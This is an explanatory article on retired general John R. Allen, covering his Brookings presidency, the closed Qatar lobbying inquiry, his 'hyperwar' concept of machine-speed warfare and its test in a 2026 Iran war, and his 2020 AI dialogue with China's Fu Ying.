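# John R. Allen on AI and war: Brookings, the dialogue with Fu Ying, and "hyperwar"

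## Who is John Allen, and why did he leave Brookings?

John R. Allen is a retired four-star general of the US Marine Corps who led the Brookings Institution, a large think tank in Washington, from November 2017 to June 2022. People who follow AI and war know him for developing, with the AI entrepreneur Amir Husain, the idea of "hyperwar", in which AI automates most decisions and fighting runs faster than people can follow. They also know him for leading the American side of an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that began in October 2019, opposite Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. He left Brookings suddenly during a federal inquiry into whether he had illegally lobbied for Qatar. The Justice Department later closed the inquiry without charging him, according to his lawyer.

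### From the Marines to Brookings

Allen's standing rests first on his command in Afghanistan, where he led both the NATO force and the US troops from July 2011 to February 2013. The coalition included 50 nations and numbered nearly 150,000 at its peak. He was the first Marine general to command a theater of war, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *John Rutherford Allen*.

Allen's earlier work on China policy is more relevant to his dialogue with Fu Ying. For nearly three years he was principal director of Asia-Pacific policy in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, covering China, Taiwan, Mongolia and Southeast Asia. He also took part in the Six Party Talks, the negotiations over North Korea's nuclear weapons.

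After he retired from the Marines, his work was mostly diplomatic. He advised the secretary of defense on Middle East security and spent 15 months leading a security dialogue with Israel and the Palestinian Authority. President Obama then made him special envoy to the coalition against the Islamic State (ISIS). The coalition grew to 65 members.

Allen joined Brookings as a distinguished fellow in 2013. On October 4, 2017, Brookings announced that he would be its eighth president and listed AI among the subjects he had written on, along with Afghanistan, ISIS, immigration and election security (Brookings, 2017). He took over from Strobe Talbott on November 6.

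Brookings is a nonprofit that publishes research and policy recommendations, largely for people in government. Its publications carry a standard notice that the conclusions are the authors' own and not the institution's. The president is the chief executive and answers to a board of trustees. Allen earned more than $1 million a year in the job, as Alan Suderman and Jim Mustian of the Associated Press reported in *Brookings president resigns amid FBI probe on secret lobbying for Qatar* (2022).

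The post also suited a particular kind of diplomacy. Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I. In Track II, experts and former officials talk without representing their governments. They cannot commit their states to anything, but they can try out ideas that no serving official would want to own, and take what they hear back to people in office. The dialogue with Fu Ying was Track II. Such talks are worth little unless somebody in power listens to the participants afterwards, which is why a retired general with Allen's contacts was a good person to lead one. (Those same contacts were at the center of the Qatar inquiry.)

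### AI work at Brookings

Brookings started its Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative in 2018, Allen's first full year as president. According to Brookings (2025), the initiative aims to improve the governance of new technologies through research and by bringing together people from technology and policy. Allen also wrote the introduction to a series of papers by Brookings scholars on how emerging technologies would affect their own fields. He called for thinking early about how to get the benefits while limiting the risks, according to the text reposted in beSpacific's *Brookings – A blueprint for the future of AI*. The initiative continued after his presidency, and in 2025 Brookings hired Elham Tabassi, who had led the writing of the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, to direct it.

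Allen wrote most of his work on AI policy in these years with Darrell West, who ran the governance studies program. Their first joint work, *How artificial intelligence is transforming the world* (2018), is a survey for policymakers that covers finance, national security, health care, criminal justice, transportation and cities, and ends with nine recommendations. These include giving researchers more access to data without giving up privacy, putting more public money into unclassified AI research, training the workforce, creating a federal advisory committee on AI, and having the federal government work with states and cities. A bill then before Congress gave such a committee 540 days to report, and West and Allen proposed cutting that to 180 because the field was moving so quickly.

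The remaining four recommendations concern rules. West and Allen wanted regulators to set broad objectives rather than regulate specific algorithms, take complaints of bias seriously, keep mechanisms for human oversight, and penalize malicious uses while improving cybersecurity. They were wary of heavier regulation and argued that the European Union's data protection law would put European software designers at a serious disadvantage.

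Amazon paid for that report. Allen was on the board of directors of SparkCognition, an AI company, and the board of advisers of Amida Technology. Brookings disclosed this at the end of the text and noted that both companies worked in fields the report discussed. Nothing suggests that Amazon or either company shaped the advice, but a reader weighing a case for light regulation would want to know about these ties.

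Two years later, in *Turning Point* (2020), West and Allen asked more of government. Their recommendations included stronger public oversight, a clearer definition of when companies are culpable, outside audits to reduce bias, tighter privacy rules, and insurance against AI risks. They also called for formal impact assessments for AI and a revival of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until Congress abolished it in 1995. At an August 2020 event for the book, Allen said he wanted to shorten the gap between a technology's arrival and the creation of a body to govern it, the trade news site MeriTalk reported.

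The book has a chapter on national defense, and Allen explained his position at the same event, in Brookings' *Why the World Is at a Turning Point with Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He said that much of what AI can do for armed forces has nothing to do with killing. It can speed up intelligence analysis and help commanders compare courses of action. Weapons that choose to kill on their own are different, because the law of war requires a commander to judge whether force is necessary, to tell combatants from innocents, and to use no more force than the mission needs. "We are nowhere near an algorithm that can do that," he said. Until one exists, he expected the United States and its allies to keep a human in the decision, but he thought many of their opponents would not.

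A reviewer for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mostly praised the book but criticized it for not discussing the technology industry's economic power and political influence. West and Allen propose company ethicists, ethics codes and internal review boards. The reviewer asked whether executives would treat these safeguards as more than advice, and whether Americans trust the companies to put the right people in charge of them. The complaint is fair, because an internal review board can restrain a company only if its executives have a reason to heed it. The book's proposals for audits and liability would provide that reason, but its ethics codes would not.

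### The Qatar inquiry

The law at issue was the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which allows people to lobby for foreign governments but requires them to register with the Justice Department. Senators Grassley, Cornyn and colleagues (2022) wrote to the attorney general that Congress designed it to make people register so that the public can see who is acting for whom. The law firm Wiley Rein noted in *Court Records Reveal Investigation into Retired General’s Undisclosed Political Advocacy for Qatar* (2022) that a person can count as a foreign agent even without a contract or pay.

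In June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf countries blockaded Qatar over its alleged ties to terrorist groups, and President Trump at first appeared to take their side. Allen was then a fellow at Brookings, which announced about four months later that he would be its president.

Most of what the public knows about his part comes from an affidavit by an FBI agent, Babak Adib. The Associated Press set out its contents in a story that a public radio network carried as Michigan Public's *FBI seizes retired general's data related to Qatar lobbying*. By the FBI's account, Allen worked with Richard Olson, a former US ambassador to the Emirates and Pakistan, and Imaad Zuberi, a political donor with business ties to the region. On June 9 Allen emailed H.R. McMaster, the national security adviser. He wrote that the Qataris were "asking for some help" and wanted the White House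 or the State Department to call on all sides to act with restraint. Rex Tillerson, the secretary of state, then made a statement along those lines. (The Associated Press put it two days after the email, while Senator Elizabeth Warren's office later put it on the same day.)

Allen and Olson also flew to Doha to meet the emir. The affidavit alleges that Allen advised the Qataris there to use the full range of information operations, including "black" ones, a term that usually means covert and sometimes illegal. Back in Washington, the two men lobbied members of Congress, especially supporters of a House resolution that linked Qatar to terrorist financing. Representative Ted Lieu told investigators that he did not recall exactly what Allen said but had the impression that Allen was there to support the Qatari officials.

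According to the affidavit, Allen suggested before the trip that he receive a $20,000 "speaker's fee", though he was not giving a speech, with a longer-term arrangement to follow. Zuberi paid for his first-class flight. The Associated Press found no indication that anyone paid the fee, and Allen's spokesman said he never received one. The affidavit also alleges that during the same period Allen was pursuing at least one multimillion-dollar deal with the Qatari government for a company whose board he sat on.

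Allen denies wrongdoing. He has said that he never worked as an agent of Qatar and that he acted to prevent a war in the Gulf that would have put US troops at risk. His spokesman said he cooperated voluntarily with the investigation. According to the affidavit, Allen acknowledged in an interview that he had met members of Congress to convey Qatar's position. He does not deny that he was active on Qatar's crisis, but he disputes that he was acting on Qatar's behalf. The unpaid fee does not settle that dispute, because FARA can apply to unpaid work.

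All the alleged lobbying took place before Allen became president of Brookings, but investigators alleged that he used his Brookings email account for it in 2017, as Clifton (2022) reported in *Brookings president resigns after being accused of illegally lobbying for Qatar*. Responsible Statecraft (2022) quoted Brookings rules that barred staff from lobbying. In the affidavit, the FBI also alleged that Allen gave investigators a "false version of events" in a 2020 interview, when he was president, and that he failed to hand over relevant emails in response to a grand jury subpoena. Investigators did not claim that anyone else at Brookings took part.

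### Resignation and the end of the case

In April 2022, federal prosecutors in California applied for a warrant to search Allen's electronic communications, and the FBI seized the data. The matter became public on June 7, when the 77-page application appeared on a court website, apparently by mistake. The court removed it after the Associated Press asked about it.

Brookings put Allen on leave the next day. He resigned on Sunday, June 12. In his letter to the trustees, he wrote that he was leaving with a heavy heart and knew it was "best for all concerned in this moment". The letter did not mention the warrant. A Brookings spokesperson said he had resigned so that the institution could pursue its work "without distraction".

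On January 31, 2023, Suderman and Mustian (2023), in *Feds drop lobbying probe of retired general, lawyer says*, reported that the Justice Department had told Allen's lawyer, David Schertler, that it was closing its investigation of Allen and would file no charges. A law enforcement official confirmed this anonymously. The department declined to comment, so its reasons are unknown. Schertler called it "unfair" that the release of a confidential document had damaged his client's reputation and livelihood.

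An agent writes a warrant affidavit to persuade a judge that a search will probably turn up evidence, and the person under investigation gets no say in it, so the affidavit does not prove that Allen broke the law. Some headlines at the time went further than the affidavit could support. The headline of a June 10 press release from Senator Warren's office, *Senator Warren Requests Information From Secretaries Blinken, Austin* (2022), referred to "General Allen's Illegal Lobbying for Qatar", qualified only by the word "allegations" before it. The decision not to charge Allen does not clear him on the facts either, because prosecutors drop cases for many reasons and no court ever heard this one. Olson and Zuberi pleaded guilty to federal crimes, including a FARA offense in Zuberi's case, but their pleas are not evidence of what Allen knew or intended.

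The affair reopened an older question about foreign money at Brookings. Qatar had given it tens of millions of dollars over 14 years. Allen decided in 2019 to take no new Qatari donations, and the funding ended in 2021. In July 2022 Senator Warren wrote to Brookings about its handling of financial conflicts of interest, arguing that the public deserved to know how foreign countries and corporations buy influence through think tanks (Senator Warren's office, 2022). Brookings's written reply did not satisfy her. In a second letter, announced on October 3 (Senator Warren's office, 2022), she asked how Brookings made sure that its agreements with foreign governments left its research independent. She also doubted that it could keep its leaders from improper lobbying.

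### After Brookings

Allen has stayed in defense and technology. The aerospace company Electra's page *Gen. John R. Allen, USMC (Ret.)*, which has a 2026 copyright notice, lists him as a current strategic adviser to Microsoft, a board member of the chip maker Polar Semiconductor, and a senior fellow at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which does research for the US military. *General (Retd.) John Allen*, an undated profile from the British defense think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), lists him as a distinguished fellow in cyber and technology. He shares five AI-related patents and advises several start-ups. Electra and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences still introduce him as one of the originators of "hyperwar".

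## What did Allen and Husain mean by "hyperwar", and does the argument hold?

Allen and Husain gave the word "hyperwar" its present meaning of war run largely by AI at machine speed. The word is older, and they acknowledge in *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting*, an extract from a later book, that people used it in the Second World War for a conflict with many theaters at once. Richard Szafranski, a US Air Force colonel, also wrote a chapter called "Parallel War and Hyperwar" for Schneider and Grinter's *Battlefield of the Future* (1998). Allen and Husain predicted that AI would speed up war and that the faster side would win. Recent wars support the prediction about speed much better than the prediction about winning.

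### From a magazine article to a NATO proposal

Husain founded and ran SparkCognition, a company in Austin, Texas, that sold AI to industry and the military. Allen joined its board in June 2016. In an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation as *Hyperwar Ascendant*, Husain dates their work on hyperwar to 2015. They published the idea in July 2017 in "On Hyperwar", an article in the US Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings*, and compared the coming change to the arrival of cavalry, the rifled musket and Blitzkrieg. In *Hyperwar*, Steel (2021) quotes their definition of the term as a conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting that a fighting force repeats.

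Allen soon took the idea to NATO. He led a project on the alliance's future for GLOBSEC, a Slovak think tank, and sent the results to NATO's secretary general in November 2017, the month he started at Brookings. The final report, *One Alliance* (Lindley-French, Brzezinski and colleagues, 2017), proposed a research agency like the Pentagon's DARPA and a "Hyper War Centre of Excellence" to bring together work on AI and cyber defense and to train NATO's leaders. In *Future War NATO?*, Lindley-French (2017) summarized a companion paper he co-wrote with Allen, which gives two scenarios for a naval battle in 2025. In one, Russia defeats a NATO task force because the allies had not invested in AI, quantum computing and drone swarms. In the other, they had invested, and the task force successfully defends itself.

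The meaning of "hyperwar" kept changing. In the GLOBSEC report, it is a future war so advanced and destructive that its effects would be worse than those of the Second World War, and humans "must remain at the centre of decision-making". In their next *Proceedings* article, which the U.S. Naval Institute published in August 2018, Allen and Husain wrote that the speed would come almost equally from AI analysis of intelligence and AI advice to commanders. By December 2021 Allen was defining hyperwar as the acceleration of conflict through advancing technologies, according to *AI Will Change War* (Allen and Husain, 2021), a summary of a talk for the Pentagon. Almost any modern war fits that description, so the 2017 definition is more useful to test, because a war could fail to meet it.

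### How speed is supposed to win

The OODA loop comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. A force that completes the loop faster can act on the current situation while its opponent is still reacting to an earlier one. In *AI is Shaping the Future of War*, Husain (2021) describes the loop as many smaller loops running in parallel, made up of tasks that suit machines. Software picks out targets in sensor data, compares possible plans and guides weapons. The loop slows down wherever it has to wait for a person, so most of the gain in speed comes from removing people from most of the steps. Commanders supply the intent, and machines make the thousands of decisions needed to carry it out.

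"On Hyperwar" described four features of such a war, which C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) lists:

- **Unlimited command capacity.** People tire and can attend to only so much, but a military can copy decision-making software onto as many cheap computers as it likes.
- **Perfect coordination.** Software can bring many sensors and weapons together in one place, strike, and disperse them again.
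- **Simpler logistics.** Robots need no food and no medical evacuation.
- **Instant adaptation.** Machines change their plans as the mission changes or as they lose some of their number.

Coordination matters most, because it is how a small force is supposed to beat a large one. Suppose a defender spreads 300 troops evenly over ten sites. An attacker with 100 troops who concentrates on one site outnumbers the 30 defenders there by more than three to one, and can repeat this at the next site if help arrives too late. Commanders have always tried to concentrate their forces this way. Husain suggests that an AI could divide the battlefield into a grid, keep recalculating the balance of forces in every cell, which no human staff could do fast enough, and look for the moves that do the most damage for the least loss.

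There is some evidence for this. The defense analyst John Arquilla writes in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that in a 2019 wargame at Fort Benning, a small defending force that used AI to run its reconnaissance soundly beat a much larger attacker that relied on people. The claim about logistics is weaker. Allen and Husain wrote that autonomous weapons would principally need energy and ammunition, but machines also need spare parts and repairs. Husain had reason to know this, because one of SparkCognition's products, SparkPredict, predicted when machines would fail.

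### Who gains, and who gets hurt

The 2018 article set out six implications:

- Small, rich countries gain power, because money, talent and technology start to matter more than population.
- Insurgents build autonomous weapons from cheap commercial parts and destabilize countries that cannot counter them.
- Regional powers with nuclear weapons feel freer to act against rivals with conventional forces.
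- Major powers with large, aging forces modernize them cheaply by adding autonomy to old equipment.
- Privacy may collapse in many places, because AI makes it practical to collect and use far more data, in peacetime as well as in war.
- More precise weapons, and more willingness to lose machines, should reduce civilian casualties but may make wars easier to sell politically.

Allen and Husain worried that leaders would find war more acceptable once they were losing machines instead of soldiers. This is a serious problem for their case. They offered no remedy, because they thought the military benefits of a faster OODA loop were too great to ignore. They wrote only that the United States had to prepare for more conflict and reprisals. The machines would also protect only the side that owned them, and civilians on the other side would still be in danger.

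Husain's examples do not show that most of the scenarios in *Hyperwar*, his book with several other contributors, had already come to pass, as he wrote in 2021. He cites China's conversion of old J-6 and J-7 fighters into drones, but according to the 2018 article, China had already been doing this "for years". The drone attack on a Saudi oil facility at Abqaiq shows that drones had spread, not that AI was making the decisions. Azerbaijan used Turkish drones against Armenia, but by Husain's own account pilots hundreds of miles away controlled them. The forecasts about cheap drones have held up well, but none of these cases shows people no longer taking part in the decisions.

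### Thirty drones in a minute

An invented example shows why the argument about speed is hard to dismiss. Thirty drones will reach a base within 60 seconds. The base keeps a human in the loop, meaning a person must approve each shot before a machine fires it, and each approval takes 10 seconds. One operator can approve six shots in 60 seconds, so the base needs five operators to approve a shot at every drone. If the radar takes the first 20 seconds to identify the drones, each operator has time for only four approvals and the base needs eight operators. It is probably cheaper for the attacker to add drones than for the base to add trained operators.

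The base could ask for a single approval covering the whole group. This takes one person 10 seconds, but it repeats any misidentification thirty times. If identifications are wrong 2% of the time, thirty independent identifications have about a 45% chance of including at least one error, but the errors come one at a time, and an operator who notices one can stop. A single identification for the whole group has a 98% chance of causing no wrongful shots and a 2% chance of causing thirty. Both methods average 0.6 wrongful shots per attack, but thirty at once, at a neighbor's aircraft for instance, could look like the start of a war.

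Navies already accept automatic fire in a narrow case, the last-ditch defense of a ship. The Phalanx gun on US Navy ships can choose targets and fire at them by itself while a person watches and can stop it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) uses the gun to discuss how shrinking reaction times could make human supervisors a liability. But a ship under missile attack is a fairly easy case, since almost anything flying at it that fast is hostile. Hyperwar would apply the same reasoning to whole campaigns, where it is much harder to tell what is hostile.

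### Accidental escalation

The political scientist Michael Horowitz examined this danger in "When Speed Kills", a 2019 article on how autonomous weapons could affect arms races, crises and escalation in war. He also gave it as a talk, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. The worry is that a government that thinks it could lose in minutes has a reason to strike first, or to hand decisions to machines that nobody has tested properly. If both sides do this, their machines may exchange fire before either government understands what set them off. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarizes the arguments about such "flash wars".

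For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) ran a wargame at the research organization RAND in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. A wargame can show that something is possible but not how likely it is, and they called for more games with other scenarios. Physical limits reduce this risk a little. Software can decide in milliseconds, but ships take hours or days to arrive, which gives governments time to talk. Cyberattacks and missiles already within range leave much less time.

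Allen had warned of rapid escalation in 2020, but in his 2021 talk he treated pressure on the enemy as an advantage. He argued that moving quickly would force opponents to cut their own OODA loop to zero, leading to a "moral collapse". It might, but an opponent under that much pressure could also automate its own forces or attack early, which are the reactions the critics fear.

Husain addressed such worries in 2017, when he told C4ISRNET that with too little human control too soon, "we risk compromising transparency and safety", but that with too much, an enemy that decides faster would win. He expected that a person might still have to pull the trigger for the foreseeable future, particularly in peacetime and low-intensity conflict, and that people would decide whether to start a war. His position is sensible, but it leaves open how much human control is enough in a large war, where the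 pressure to automate is greatest. Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that a total ban was unrealistic and called instead for "circuit breakers".

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay doubt that people will become less important at all. They argue that AI makes prediction easier, but that a decision also needs good data and a judgment about what matters, and both become more valuable as prediction gets easier. Software may estimate a 90% chance that a building is a barracks, but somebody still has to decide whether that is enough when there may be a school next door. Allen and Husain would have people set the broad goals and leave the rest to machines, but this kind of judgment can be needed for every target.

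### The 2026 Iran war

The US and Israeli air war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, is the best large-scale test of the hyperwar argument so far. US forces conducted over 13,000 strikes in 39 days, according to Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that this was the highest rate of precision strikes in modern US history. GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* reported a claim close to Allen and Husain's from Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign. He said that AI tools were helping his forces make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

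AI's contribution to that pace is less clear. Katrina Manson, who has written a book about Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting program, said in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, but that this "doesn't have to be because of AI". Planners can also draw up target lists long before a war. People still approved the strikes, so this was not hyperwar by the 2017 definition. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* argues that targeting remained a command process, with officers deciding which risks to accept.

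The approvals may not have meant much, however. Arquilla puts the average in the opening weeks at about 500 targets a day, which leaves just under three minutes for each. The US Air Force's goal of 1,000 an hour would leave less than four seconds. He assumes that officers consider one target at a time, but several teams can work at once, and they can study a target for days beforehand. Still, reviewers who cannot keep up will tend to accept whatever the machine recommends.

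On the first day of the war, a US cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Arquilla gives the toll as 150 dead, including 120 children, while the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* puts it at over 170. The school stood next to a Revolutionary Guard facility. Accounts of the cause differ:

- Arquilla blames both the AI, for using data from before the school opened a decade ago, and the people who approved the strike without checking recent satellite images.
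- Kevin Baker, whose argument Common Dreams' *Artificial Intelligence Warfare* relays, blames people: those who failed to update the target database, those who designed Maven, and those who built battle plans around it.
- Palantir, which makes Maven's software, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).
- The Arms Control Association considers it unclear whether AI played any role.

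If old data caused the school's destruction, a faster OODA loop would only have made it happen sooner, while more time to check the data might have prevented it.

The speed did not win the war either. Iran fired over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, and in June its government was still in place and still had a stranglehold over the Strait of Hormuz, Foreign Affairs reported. Arquilla wrote in an August essay for *Noema* that bombing a country into submission had failed again, as it had in Korea and Vietnam, and that AI had not changed this. He had already made the argument in April in *In Iran, air power fails America once again*. A faster loop is little use against an enemy whose plan is to hold out. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran Project Maven, explained in CFR's *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* that Iran knew it would lose a conventional fight, so it decided at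 the outset not to have one. It only had to make victory seem not worth the trouble, as Breaking Defense (2026) put it.

Another reading is more favorable to Allen and Husain. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes the analyst Schmitt's argument that the United States failed to keep up the tempo and scale of its first strikes and so gave Iran time to adapt. Even if Schmitt is right, the fast start was not enough.

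Arquilla objects to strategic bombing, not to automation itself. He is enthusiastic about Ukraine's drone warfare, in which one operator may guide several drones toward the battle and pick targets before AI takes over the final attack. AI can also finish an attack when Russian jamming cuts the radio link. He thinks such methods bring war close to a "watershed moment". This is the best evidence for hyperwar so far, and it comes from short-range fighting in which drones face jamming and seconds matter.

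Allen also discussed Ukraine in an interview on the podcast Summation with Auren Hoffman on March 17, 2026, during the Iran war. Hoffman's list of topics for the episode, *Retired 4-star General John Allen on Iran, AI hyperwar, and Taiwan’s future*, includes why the fighting in Ukraine is bringing autonomous weapons sooner than any defense department predicted, and what "nobody is asking" about the US operation in Iran.

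### The commercial interest

Allen and Husain both had a commercial interest in persuading militaries to prepare for hyperwar. When "On Hyperwar" appeared, Husain was running SparkCognition and Allen had been on its board for about a year. The company worked on AI for air combat, had a joint venture with Boeing, and published the book through its own press. The 2018 *Proceedings* article disclosed both men's positions. The biography of Allen in the GLOBSEC report omitted his board seat, though the report urged NATO to work with new technology companies and presented the proposed hyperwar center as a way to do so. In 2021 Husain called on the Pentagon to give "smaller, innovative companies" faster funding and less paperwork.

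This financial interest doesn't make the argument wrong. Boyd worked out the advantages of a faster loop long before SparkCognition existed, and critics worry about machine-speed war because they think it could happen. But the interest is a reason for caution where readers have to take the company's word, as when Husain cites its experiments to support his claim that "AI eventually wins". It is also a reason to examine the step from predicting that AI will speed up war to advising the Pentagon to buy more AI sooner, since SparkCognition stood to profit from that advice. It doesn't cast the same doubt on Allen and Husain's warning that autonomous weapons could make war easier to start, because that warning did nothing to help the company sell them.

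## What did Allen and Fu Ying's dialogue discuss, and what did they publish in 2020?

Two years after "On Hyperwar" appeared, Allen began leading talks with Chinese experts about limiting the dangers of military AI. The participants kept the talks confidential until December 2020, when Allen and Fu Ying each published an essay about them. By Allen's account, the two teams agreed that the law of war applies to AI-enabled weapons systems, that people should oversee those systems, and that the talks should continue. He reported no agreement on which targets or data should be off limits, though the teams had discussed both.

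### Fu Ying and the start of the talks

Fu had been China's ambassador to the Philippines, Australia and the United Kingdom, a vice foreign minister, and chair of the foreign affairs committee of China's legislature. By 2019 she chaired the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which opened at Tsinghua University in Beijing in November 2018 and lists policy advice among its aims. Like Allen, Fu had left government but could still expect officials to listen to her.

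In July 2019, Tsinghua hosted the World Peace Forum, a security conference that included a session on governing AI. Afterwards, Brookings asked Fu whether the two sides could hold a dialogue on AI and national security. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, gave this account at the Brookings webinar *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025).

Chris Meserole, who helped launch the dialogue from Brookings, said it began around 2018. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, had recently shown how fast AI was improving. People in Washington and Beijing were talking about an AI arms race, but the two countries had hardly any contact on the subject. Meserole believed the norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had started between two countries and later reached the rest of the world, so he thought AI norms might do the same.

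The Berggruen Institute, a think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, a charity founded by the Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, paid for the meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The first three rounds lasted a day each and took place in Beijing in October 2019, in Munich in February 2020 and, because of the pandemic, online in October 2020.

### How the talks worked

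Meserole said that privacy took the pressure off the participants. It also protected their governments. David Edelman, a longtime member of the American team, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the governments keep "total deniability" about whatever such talks produce. He said the dialogue was based on mutual interest, since the two governments do not trust each other on these issues.

Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, wrote that the two think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. This gave officials a way to use the results, but it also meant participants were not speaking only among themselves.

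Before the early rounds, the teams exchanged memos explaining how each understood various topics. Meserole thought the most valuable memos were about "failure modes", the ways AI systems go wrong. He reasoned that a side which thinks its rival is ignoring these failures will be tempted to cut corners too. Suppose a targeting system needs two years of testing. Officials who think the other country doesn't know how such systems fail will expect it to skip the tests and field its system two years sooner. They may then skip their own tests to keep up.

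A memo from the other side's experts describing the same failures weakens that excuse. Meserole said the memos helped him and his colleagues answer people who wanted to rush military AI into service. But a government can understand the risks and still skip the tests because it wants to be first. The memos could also show only what the experts knew, and the experts did not run either country's weapons programs.

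Side conversations and dinners also helped. Meserole said the teams already had personal relationships to draw on by the time the pandemic forced them online.

At some point the teams also began discussing invented crises. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming researcher at the Hoover Institution, wrote scenarios in which an AI system caused an accident. She made sure nobody could tell whether the system was American or Chinese, which let people discuss the mistake without having to defend their own country. Sometimes the Chinese team supplied the scenarios, and Schneider found that each side's choices revealed what it feared most. She did not date the first scenarios, so they may have come after the 2020 essays.

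Allen's own contribution is less clear. He led the American team, and Xiao and Zhu credit him and Fu with initiating the project. Meserole did much of the work to set it up, and Schneider designed the exercises. None of them connects Allen with a particular proposal made during the talks. He deserves credit for leading the talks and reporting their results, but the ideas came from a larger group.

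### What Allen reported

The Berggruen Institute, which helped fund the dialogue, also introduced it to the public through its magazine *Noema*, which published the essays on December 17, 2020. *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020) has a short shared introduction, followed by separate essays under their own names. Only the points that both of them reported can safely count as common ground, though people sometimes treat the piece as a joint statement.

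Allen listed four subjects that the teams had discussed:

- **Off-limits targets.** Whether AI-enabled weapons systems need new limits on what they may attack, and whether some places should be "AI-free zones".
- **Proportionality and human oversight.** How to use both to keep a conflict from escalating by accident.
- **Off-limits data.** Whether to restrict the data that militaries use to train these systems, and whether countries should agree not to corrupt each other's data. Corrupted data could make a system mistake civilian targets for military ones.
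- **International norms.** What part the United States and China should play in creating them.

He then described worries both teams shared. AI that learns from data often fails in ways people do not expect or understand, so the teams wanted more testing and more research into explainable AI. They also worried that the speed of AI systems could quickly escalate a conflict, that the weapons would spread to groups outside government control, and that mistakes or misuse would kill civilians.

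Both teams affirmed that the use of AI-enabled weapons systems should follow international law, particularly the principles of distinction and proportionality, and that both developers and operators should have training and bear responsibility for this. They also affirmed that the systems should work under "appropriate human oversight or control" and that the two sides should keep talking. Allen added that these were the experts' views and not necessarily those of their governments.

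Distinction means a force may attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack on a military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military gain. If software correctly identifies an ammunition truck outside a crowded clinic, somebody still has to weigh the patients' lives against what the truck is worth in the battle that day. More training data will make the software better at recognizing trucks, but it won't settle how much harm to the patients is excessive.

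"Proportionality" is also the name of a different rule, which says that a country defending itself may use only as much force as the attack justifies. Fu wrote about both this rule and civilian harm. Allen tied proportionality to preventing escalation, which fits the self-defense rule better. The teams could therefore both affirm "proportionality" while one person was thinking of the clinic and another of the size of a counterattack. They later wrote a glossary to catch such misunderstandings.

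The second point is also vague. *Noema*'s editor, Gardels, described the shared aim as keeping human commanders "always in the loop" in *The U.S. and China Can Stop AI Warfare Before It Starts*, an article that accompanied the essays. Allen's weaker wording, "appropriate" oversight, could mean that a person approves every shot, or that a person watches a screen and can press a stop button.

### What Fu added

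Fu described three hazards. First, technical defects may make it hard for attackers to limit their strikes, which could kill civilians and escalate the conflict. Second, training data can be biased, or a foreign country can contaminate it, and commanders may then act on false reconnaissance. The third is the difficulty of getting people and machines to work together, which she called the "ultimate challenge". She argued that machines lack intuition, emotion and a sense of responsibility, and that their poor common sense could make a crisis worse.

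Fu did not want a total ban on weapons that find and kill people by themselves. She thought that countries would not agree on one, that any talks would drag on, and that the military use of AI was "all but inevitable". It would be more practical, she wrote, to require the weapons to comply with existing law. Her judgment about what was negotiable in 2020 is reasonable, but it also suits the two countries with the most to lose from a ban. Her approach relies heavily on existing law, and Fu herself doubted that AI could yet meet its requirements.

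The Chinese team had a more specific proposal, to grade weapons by how much they do on their own. Fu gave five possible levels: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. The names resemble the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. With a scale like this, negotiators could ask for stricter human control at the higher levels without having to agree on what counts as an "autonomous weapon".

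But Fu did not say where one level ends and the next begins, or what rules would apply to each. One weapon can also move between levels. A ship's gun belongs near the bottom of the scale when it waits for an operator's approval, and near the top when the crew lets it fire by itself. The levels would therefore have to describe how a crew uses a weapon at a given moment, which is much harder for another country to check than the type of weapon.

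### Where the essays differ

Allen and Fu differed most on software that advises commanders. Fu wrote that countries should prohibit decision-support systems that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Taken literally, this would ban every such system, because by her own account no AI has a human sense of responsibility. She may have meant only some systems, such as those that recommend a strike without estimating the danger to civilians. Allen did not include the prohibition in his list of what the two sides agreed, though it is easy to read it as part of the agreement because Fu's sentence directly follows one about what both sides agreed. A literal ban would have ruled out hyperwar as Allen and Husain imagined it, since they expected about half of the gain in speed to come from AI advice to commanders.

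Fu used part of her essay to present Beijing's record, including President Xi Jinping's proposal for a G20 meeting on AI and a Chinese initiative on data security, and said China was ready to cooperate. Allen did not speak for Washington in this way, but both wanted the two governments to start official talks.

Neither Allen nor Fu Ying proposed a rule on AI in nuclear command. Allen mentioned nuclear weapons only to compare an AI arms race with the Cold War, and Gardels brought up the danger of putting AI into nuclear command and control. The dialogue's first publication therefore doesn't include its best-known principle, that humans must make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

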